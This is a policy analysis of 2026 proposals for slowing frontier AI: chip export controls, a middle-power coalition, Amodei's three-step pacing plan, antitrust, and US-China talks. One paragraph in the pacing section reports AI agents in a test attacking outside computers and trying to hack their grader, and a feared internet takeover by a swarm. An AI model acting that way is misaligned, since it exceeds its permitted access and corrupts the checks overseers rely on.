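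This history would make a later offer harder to believe. Even if China accepted a ceiling, American officials who wanted to stay ahead would have the same reasons to refuse it chips, and both proposals would allow this. Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. Belfield writes that his agreement would at least give China a path to fewer restrictions, but he expects the agency that certifies states to consist of American allies, without China. If so, China, whose membership matters most, would have no way to qualify.

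Export controls that a rival has no way to get lifted also encourage it to stop needing the goods. Each year that China spends building its own chip industry reduces what members can offer it later. Such controls also give China reason to see a compute limit as another attempt to hold it back. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, reports that after the November rule China's commerce ministry accused the United States of having "abused export controls" and threatened countermeasures. China can withhold supplies too. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

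Belfield replies that keeping the controls preserves the option of using them for an agreement. He is right that the United States can't offer to lift a restriction it has already dropped. When it allowed H200 sales, it asked for a tariff and got no commitment on training. But the option is less useful if the other side doubts that the United States will use it.

Members could make the offer more credible by writing it into the agreement. Any state that accepted the ceiling and admitted inspectors would be entitled to a stated number of chips each year, for use in declared data centres, unless members voted to stop the deliveries. Members would have to accept some risk, because a state could collect chips for several years and then leave, and those chips would keep working.

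Rented computing power would be a safer inducement, since the owner can switch it off the same day. The November rule could be adapted for this, as it already exempts one use of rented chips, the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The United States could also license data centres whose Chinese customers kept their training runs below the ceiling and let inspectors confirm it. China would regain access it has just lost, and members could withdraw that access if China broke the limit. China might still refuse to depend on computers that the United States could turn off, as it refused most of the H200s.

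## Starting without the United States and China

The United States needs help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to keep AI chips from other countries. These four could in principle withhold the same goods from the United States. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would use such economic pressure to stop the United States and China from developing superintelligence. Middle powers are countries that have substantial economies or influence but cannot match the United States or China. Miotti co-wrote the plan with three others, and any two states could have brought his 2023 draft treaty into force.

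### The terms of the plan

No middle power can seriously compete in a race to superintelligence or single-handedly persuade a superpower to stop. A middle power could ally with the United States or China and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". But the alliance would not protect it if the winner lost control of its superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues conclude that most middle powers would do better to jointly oppose the development of superintelligence by anyone.

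Members would adopt limits and inspections, for which the plan suggests using Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft. They would have to rewrite Article IV, because it requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve every monitored training run. Members would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.

The penalties would rise with the danger of an outsider's research, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. Members would agree in advance which penalty followed which breach and would impose it together, so that a superpower could not direct its retaliation at whoever acted first. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This claim has the same weak legal basis as the MIRI draft's provision on force,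 and the threat is less credible because the members would be making it against countries with far stronger armed forces.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to take part without provoking a superpower or paying for pressure too weak to work. The summary of the plan names no founding members and sets no special terms for a superpower that wants to join.

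The population test is harder to meet than the GDP test. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce roughly 30% of world GDP but have only about 9% of the world's people. To meet the population test, they would need India, which has nearly 18%, or several other large developing countries. China is courting many of the same countries. The Brussels Times cites the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026, which promotes open-source models and focuses on the Global South.

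A group could also pass both tests and still have little power over the chip supply. India, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany, France, Italy and Spain would pass, if the EU's common trade policy let its members join separately. Their main leverage over chip production would be the German mirrors and lasers in ASML's machines. A test based on members' share of key supplies would measure leverage better than GDP or population does.

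### What members could withhold

The timings below are rough estimates based on how companies use each of these things.

| What members could withhold | Main holders | When outsiders would feel it | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months | Tariffs, threats to reduce military protection |
| Chipmaking machines and servicing | Netherlands, Japan | Months for servicing, years for new machines | American limits on technology, Chinese limits on minerals |
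| Access to their markets | EU, Japan, India | At once for sales, much later for training | Tariffs, loss of access to AI models |
| Data-centre sites | Gulf states, Southeast Asia, Europe | Days for existing sites, years for planned ones | Companies invest elsewhere |
| Capital | Gulf states, Norway, Japan | Within months | Limits or taxes on investors' American assets |

Restricting the supply of high-bandwidth memory is probably the fastest way to slow the growth of computing power. Two of the three companies that make it, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, and the third, Micron, is American. If South Korea stopped exporting this memory, production of AI chips would fall once chipmakers used up their stocks, because Micron could not quickly replace both of its rivals. But chips are South Korea's largest export, and the country relies on American troops to help deter North Korea.

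A ban on selling chipmaking machines would take longer to work, because factories could keep using the ones they have. ASML could disrupt production sooner by refusing to service them. This would first hurt TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which also depends on American protection. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, so the United States already has a way to retaliate against Dutch and Japanese manufacturers.

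China could respond by withholding minerals. *Beijing hold'em*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), argues that Europe has considerable leverage over China too but no strategy for using it.

Some analysts see this interdependence as an opening for negotiation. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (JIIA, 2026) argues that Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI and chip supply chains, shows that the United States cannot build military AI alone. It suggests that allies use the initiative to seek shared standards for military AI. Allies could do this without threatening to cut off supplies, so they would give up much less than under the coalition's plan.

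The United States' large consumer market would give it an advantage in a tariff war. Buehrer and Forman (2026), in *Economic Power, Industrial Readiness, and Deterrence*, put that market at roughly double the size of China's or the European Union's. A coalition would need several large markets to match it.

The US government can also cut off access to AI models quickly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The coalition's own import restrictions would also cut off its members' companies and public services from the American models they use.

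Members could shut down the data centres on their territory within days. But most frontier training would continue, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China. Foreign sites may become more valuable if American companies struggle to build at home. The Brussels Times reports that local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 American data-centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026.

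The same article says that the largest cloud companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026, at higher interest rates than most borrowers of similar standing paid. If foreign investors stopped buying these bonds, the companies would have to pay more to borrow, though American investors might buy many of the bonds instead. Selling shares in the companies would have less effect, because the shares would only pass to another owner.

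### Growth in three steps

Suppose drafters divide the obligations into three steps. In the first, ten states with 5% of the world's AI compute register their chips and admit inspectors. This places little burden on them, but it does not reduce the risk, because nobody trains less. The members learn whether the inspections work, which will be useful if a larger agreement follows.

In the second step, the coalition passes the 20% tests and has 12% of the world's AI compute. Members stop selling AI hardware to outsiders and stop buying their AI services. Lost trade and retaliation cost members 1% of their income each year. If South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan are not members, the United States and China can keep training almost as before, so members bear a heavy cost without reducing the risk.

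How long members carry this burden depends on when a leading state agrees to join. If the chance of that is one in five each year, they should expect to wait five years on average, or twenty years if the chance is one in twenty. A government that joined expecting five years would have good reason to leave if it later came to expect twenty.

The third step begins when the United States joins. A compute limit takes effect only then, and it covers 84% of the world's AI compute (the earlier members' 12% plus the American 72%), so the risk can fall substantially. China is still outside, so the limit would have to be high enough, or the pressure on China strong enough, to keep China from overtaking the members.

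The second step might reduce the risk by itself if the main suppliers took part. The stock of AI computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so if all new supply ended, the stock would be 40% of what it would otherwise have been after one year, and 16% after two. That would slow the race, but the coalition would probably achieve less than that because Micron and China's own chipmakers would keep producing.

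Drafters could therefore delay the trade restrictions until those suppliers had joined. This would spare the other members the cost of restrictions that did not yet work, but it would let the states most exposed to retaliation block the restrictions by staying out. A fund that compensated these states for lost exports might make them more willing to join.

Members could also apply the restrictions to every state outside the inspection system, without naming a rival. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular countries weaken the international export-control regimes, whose rules do not single out countries.

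Amadori and colleagues expect the pressure to grow as the coalition gains members, since each new member increases the disadvantage of staying outside. They think each superpower could eventually damage its rival by joining first and leaving the other isolated. But the first to join would also have to stop racing to superintelligence itself, which would help its rival win if the pressure on that rival failed. Before joining, it would therefore need good evidence that the coalition could stop its rival.

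### Security, stockpiles and defection

The countries with the most leverage over American AI also depend heavily on the United States. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that a middle power can resist coercion for long only if it can deny an attacker a quick victory and also has either strong alliances or an economy that others cannot do without. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have valuable industries, but their main ally is a country they would be trying to coerce. The United States could threaten to withdraw its protection from only one of them. The plan's promise to impose penalties together would not prevent this, because the other members could not offer an equivalent security guarantee.

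The coalition would also have few frontier developers to restrain. ECFR's *Capability club* counts 86 leading models released in 2024, 73 of them from the United States and China. A limit on members alone would therefore barely affect frontier training. Supporters of the plan can accept this because they rely mainly on trade pressure to bring in the United States and China.

Existing chips would weaken that pressure, as they would for China. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, enough to run nearly forty 10^27 FLOP training runs at the same time and finish them in 90 days. Amadori and colleagues concede that a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might accept even complete isolation to reach it. They respond that diplomacy and trade alone could work if used early, but that delay would make more extreme measures necessary.

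In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that the plan is politically impossible. He thinks it describes honestly what such a coalition would have to do, but objects that members would have no way to back down, while a country that defected could expect large rewards, such as investment, chips or lower tariffs. Leicht agrees that states in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal". He thinks they might still use it if AI damaged their economies or security badly enough. He would rather have middle powers prepare for AI's misuse and economic effects.

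Offers that might tempt members away already exist. In a trade framework with the United States, the EU pledged to buy American AI chips and align its security safeguards, though CEPA's *What the US EU 40 billion chip deal means* stresses that both commitments are provisional. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* describes Gulf states as trying to become a neutral AI hub that works with all sides. A coalition could penalise members that left, or end their preferential trade, as in the certification plan of Trager and colleagues. But heavy penalties would make governments more hesitant to join.

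Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* recommends that middle-power coalitions decide by qualified majority, because giving every member a veto lets the least ambitious one hold back the rest. Majority voting would also make it harder for Washington to block the group's decisions by winning over one government, though that government could still leave.

Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* sets out a rival strategy, in which middle powers help the United States in return for lasting access to frontier AI. This strategy would keep their alliances intact, and they could try to secure guarantees that the United States would find hard to break. The choice depends partly on whether they trust such guarantees, but mainly on how likely they think a loss of control is, because even reliable access would be worth little if the system killed everyone.

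### What middle-power governments want

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 22 leaders endorsed it, including the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They asked companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems crossed set capability thresholds.

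The call is not binding, and its organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb wants the United States and China to join later. This fits the first step of the example, in which members accept monitoring, but it gives no sign that the countries behind the call would restrict trade to get the superpowers to join.

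The signatories would also fall short of the plan's threshold. Even with the whole EU included, the countries that Hindustan Times names have less than a tenth of the world's population. The Netherlands signed, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), but Britain, France, Italy and Poland did not. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* calls Singapore the only Asian country involved. That description omits the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, but implies that neither Japan nor South Korea signed.

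Some of the same governments want more computing power of their own. In the *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026), the two countries said they intended to work more closely on AI and high-performance computing. At Davos in January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had urged middle powers to work together instead of competing for the superpowers' favour (Taipei Times, 2026). His AI minister has since called for coalitions to build AI as well as govern it. Governments with these aims might still accept a high ceiling that left room for their own projects, but the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would rule out most of those projects.

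Some leaders support a slower pace, but this has not yet led to binding commitments. In September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed pacing AI development. According to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that his country would lead work towards a global agreement. Britain will also make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

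Negotiations could also delay measures that governments can already take. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected to the September call for this reason. He says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could use existing laws to hold developers liable now.

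Miotti has since called on the United States itself to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement, in *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* (Persuasion, June 2026). If the United States did so, middle powers could join a limit that already bound the largest developer, without first paying for years of trade pressure.

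## The proposals of 2026 to slow frontier development

A coalition of middle powers would have to put pressure on the leading AI developers from outside. In 2026 some of the people who run those developers began asking governments to slow them down. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with a three-step plan in September. By the start of December Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit outside evaluators. The American and Chinese governments had begun a dialogue on AI risks, but neither had agreed to slow its developers.

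### The July letter

The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Automated development means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to this, and that nobody can predict exactly how much it would accelerate progress (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They also wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

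According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they also said that companies had not already slowed down because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down, and that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording.

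By the day after publication, 1,224 people had signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The letter was not binding, so a company could support it and keep training at full speed until the US government acted.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this has drastically sped up progress since the summer. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during a test and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

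He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. He argues that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study the dangerous behaviour directly in existing models. In 2023, when others first called for a pause, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

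| Step | Who can begin alone | What depends on others | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Any company | Whether rivals admit them too | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised to |
| Coordination among companies in democracies | Any company can adopt standards for itself | Joint limits on progress need rivals' agreement and probably government support | Amodei has outlined a possible American law |
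| Global coordination | Either government can propose talks | Limits need the consent of both the United States and China | Dialogue and a warning channel, no limits |

Amodei says companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order. The plan therefore has no accession conditions, and Anthropic could admit evaluators without waiting for OpenAI or China. For the same reason, the plan does not oblige anyone to move from admitting evaluators to adopting limits.

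### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators would have the same access as employees. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei gives METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, as an example of a suitable evaluator.

Altman promised within days that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

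Amodei (2026) writes in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the administration and leading AI companies, recommends similar steps for the industry.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. A company that invites evaluators in can ignore their advice or end the arrangement. Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. Until they do, evaluators can reveal that a company has broken its promises but cannot make it keep them.

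The evaluators' independence matters too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It also says that METR gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, though METR says it takes none from AI companies. These links do not show that either evaluator would hide a problem, but if OpenAI is to slow down because Anthropic has, it needs to trust the evaluators who confirm that Anthropic has slowed. The companies could choose evaluators jointly, or a government could appoint and pay them.

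### Why antitrust law matters

A company can decide by itself to train fewer models, but if it agrees with a competitor that both will do so, it may break American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, identifies restricting output, dividing up markets and sharing sensitive information as risks of cooperation on safety. Even if two laboratories agreed to delay their next models for six months to try to prevent a catastrophe, their customers would have fewer products to choose from and might pay more.

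An author in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that even uncertainty about the law discourages safety cooperation, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. A company that publicly promises to slow down if its competitors do may appear to be inviting them into an illegal agreement. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep such promises vague, and vague promises are harder to enforce.

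Congress could create a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified kinds of cooperation from prosecution. Lawfare has published proposals of this kind, and Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for limits on the rate of progress, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Some politicians are already urging companies to cooperate. In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But state legislators cannot change federal antitrust law.

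The American Conservative objects that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, because established companies could afford the audits and new ones could not. This is a good argument against letting the companies write their own limits in private, but a weaker one against a law that applies only to very large training runs, since a small company below the threshold would need no audits. Such a law could still protect today's leaders from newcomers trying to overtake them, so legislators would have to decide how a newcomer could get permission for a large run.

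### A company outside a pledge

If a company stays out of a voluntary pledge, its government can still bind it by law, provided it wants to. For example, if four of five leading American companies agreed to slow down and the fifth refused, Congress could pass a law that binds all five. No legislature could do the same to a country that refused to sign a treaty.

Amodei thinks regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to slow them, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called in June for government power to block dangerous models. His November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Because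 passing a law takes time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The US and Chinese governments both have some of the necessary powers. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes how American officials use export controls to decide which models companies can release, and to whom. China already reviews the content AI systems produce before companies deploy them, and could adapt that process to review safety. It is also moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, so that only approved users have access.

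These powers mostly concern the release of finished models. A company forbidden to release a model could still train it, use it for its own research and build a better one. A limit on training would need separate legal authority and inspectors inside the companies. It would also have to cover training that American companies do abroad.

A pledge among perhaps a dozen companies could become an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, if both were willing. American companies would then need to know whether the Chinese government had ordered Chinese laboratories to slow down and whether anyone could check that they had, rather than whether each laboratory had promised to.

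### A speed limit and a ceiling

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei would pursue cooperation with China at four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he would model on the SALT missile agreements. The newspaper's columnist objects that a satellite can count missiles but cannot measure how fast an AI system is improving its successor. From outside, a data centre doing that work looks the same as one answering everyday questions.

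The columnist is right about satellites, so a speed limit would need inspectors from the beginning. Evaluators inside a laboratory could record how much of its research is done by AI systems and how much computing power they use for it. Amodei concedes that companies could get around limits on such inputs. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a more basic objection in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, arguing that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. A speed limit defined by training compute would be easier to check, but as with any compute limit, better algorithms would allow faster progress than the compute figures indicated.

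Unlike a ceiling, a speed limit also preserves the leader's relative advantage. Suppose the largest American run uses 4 × 10^27 FLOP, the largest Chinese run uses 10^27, and an agreement lets each country double its figure every year. If both do, after three years the largest American run uses 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP and the largest Chinese run uses 8 × 10^27. The American run is still four times as large, and will remain so as long as both countries keep doubling.

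Now suppose the agreement also forbids any run above 10^28 FLOP. The United States reaches that ceiling after about 16 months and must stop. China reaches it two years later and catches up. China might still have worse algorithms and fewer chips for running models, but the agreement would no longer keep it behind. The speed limit alone would preserve the lead, so a government that cares most about staying ahead will prefer it and its rival will reject it.

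### China's objection

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". It also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi, although that sounds more like a foreign ministry spokesman.

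The essay gives China grounds for suspicion. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown need not cost the United States its lead, and he wants to keep controls on chips and chipmaking equipment while the two governments negotiate. China would have to slow down while the United States kept both the better models and the power to withhold hardware. Bauschard (2026) asks in *The Race to What?* how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

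Xi told Trump in November that China and the United States should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Before the September summit, China's clearest request was for looser export controls, including on high-bandwidth memory, according to TechTrenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*. The United States wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks, an exchange of threat information between the two countries' laboratories, and an end to Chinese companies training their models on the outputs of American ones. Neither country's requests included a limit on training.

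### A threat to throttle

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) starts from the same objection, that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Goldstein and Salib had already argued for cooperation in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), after a Chinese model matched recent American ones.

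A threat would not be enough without an acceptable deal, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose China values an unrestricted race at 10, a deal that lets it draw level at 9, and a deal that keeps it second at 6. It prefers to race. If throttling lowers the value of the race to 7, China prefers the deal that lets it draw level but still refuses the one that keeps it second.

China will sign only if it also expects the throttling to end when it does. If it expects to keep losing the same 3 points under the deal, even the equal deal is worth only 6 to China, and it keeps racing. The United States would therefore have to specify which restrictions it would lift once inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the limit. The chip controls in force in late 2026 come with no such offer.

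Harsh enough throttling could in theory force China to accept second place. In the example, it would have to reduce the value of racing to below 6. But China would then have a strong incentive to cheat, and to leave the agreement once it no longer needed American goods. The equal deal requires more from the United States at the start but gives China a reason to stay.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute take a different view of what might change China's mind. They modelled a two-player race, and in one possible outcome, as The New Indian Express describes it, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The sprint ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips. The newspaper's columnist complains that Amodei devotes three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip supply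 probably still matters, because it affects the gap between the players, which the model also includes. But if the finding is right, evidence of dangerous behaviour by AI systems could do more to bring China into an agreement than another export restriction.

### The American government's position

President Trump refused to slow AI development. Within three days of Amodei's essay, he had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in Ireland. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In November, Bessent called American companies' technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

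Trump has nevertheless accepted some oversight. His administration restricts the release of certain models, and its agreement with the companies supports the kind of evaluation Amodei wants. These measures let the government learn more about American systems without requiring American developers to train less than Chinese developers.

Congress may push harder, though not necessarily towards a deal. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* expects Democrats and Republican critics of China to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. If Congress writes the controls into law, the president may no longer be able to lift them in return for a Chinese limit on training.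 To keep that option, Congress could let him suspend the controls once inspectors confirm that China is complying.

### What followed the September summit

US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called these discussions candid, in-depth and constructive. At the summit, the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

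Bessent gave more detail on the eve of the next summit. He said the governments would warn each other promptly of serious incidents and exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said the two countries had established the dialogue but were still setting up the channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

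The leaders met there on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. It is unclear whether this meeting was the exchange due by November or whether officials also held a separate session. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

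The warning channel could be useful even if the dialogue goes no further. It requires neither side to slow down, so both can use it while they compete. But a government may prefer to hide an incident that reveals a secret capability or an embarrassing failure, and it may not know about an incident if the company has kept quiet. Embedded evaluators could help if the law required them to report serious incidents to the government, which could then warn the other side.

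### "We will if they will"

Some companies have made their own restraint conditional. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This goes further than a general call for caution because competitors learn that the company might match their restraint. But almost every term is loose enough that the company could later decide nobody has met its condition.

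| Term in the pledge | How it can become an excuse | What would make it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Other frontier developers | The company can always point to one more that has not slowed down | A list of named developers, which changes only on set dates |
| Slow down or pause | A short delay to one product could count | No training run above a stated compute for a stated period |
| Verifiably | The company decides whether the evidence is good enough | Evaluators whom all the companies accept decide by a deadline |
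| Expect to | The company can change its mind | A commitment with a start date and penalties |

The list of developers that must agree matters most. If a company will slow down only when two named competitors have agreed, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing, its condition has a 64% chance of being met. With five such competitors, the chance falls to 33%. These figures assume independent decisions. In practice each agreement probably makes the next more likely, but a long list still gives more companies a veto, and a list that includes every Chinese developer also gives Beijing a veto.

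If Anthropic promises to slow down after OpenAI has, and OpenAI promises to slow down after Anthropic has, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. They could avoid this by agreeing to start on the same day, for example on 1 March if evaluators at both companies confirm by 15 February that each is ready. In the United States, they might need antitrust protection to make even this simple agreement.

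A company's response to legislation is a reasonable test of its sincerity. If it says only its competitors prevent it from slowing down, it should welcome a well-designed law that would bind them too. It may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, but if it opposes every such bill, competition is probably not its real reason for continuing. Amodei passes this test so far, since he has proposed a law that would restrict his own company. Karpf's criticism that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public is harder to answer.

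A company or government can also move first. Admitting evaluators slows development very little and makes later promises easier to check, so there is no good reason to wait for others. Slowing down alone is riskier, but perhaps less so than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones closely, through published ideas, stolen secrets and the outputs of American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to follow. The article concludes that restricting American developers' computing power would shrink the American lead, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it, while holding back finished models for longer might preserve it.

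If this is right, the United States could try a modest slowdown without first getting China's consent. It could limit the risk by setting an end date. For example, American developers might observe a ceiling for six months and keep to it after that only if China had by then accepted the same ceiling and admitted inspectors. Kennedy's conditional promise on atmospheric tests was similar, though his condition was easier to check.

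## How long a limit can hold while a developer stays outside

How long a limit can last without China depends on how far behind China is. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese companies will pull ahead. By most current estimates, a six-month American trial of a compute ceiling would use up most of that lead. If the country outside the limit is further behind than China, how long the limit can last depends more on how fast that country can acquire chips.

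### How far behind the outsiders are

Every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests. Other researchers have looked only at hacking and cyber defence skills. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports results from Britain's AI safety institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate.

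| Models | Period | Months behind the frontier | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, overall | 2023–2025 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | about 8 | CAISI |
| Open-weight, overall | early 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, cyber | August 2026 | 4 to 7 | British institute |
| Open-weight, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

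Some of the variation comes from the method. Developers release models months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 says analysts can compare the Chinese model with the next better American model, the next worse one, or a line fitted through them all, and prefers the line.

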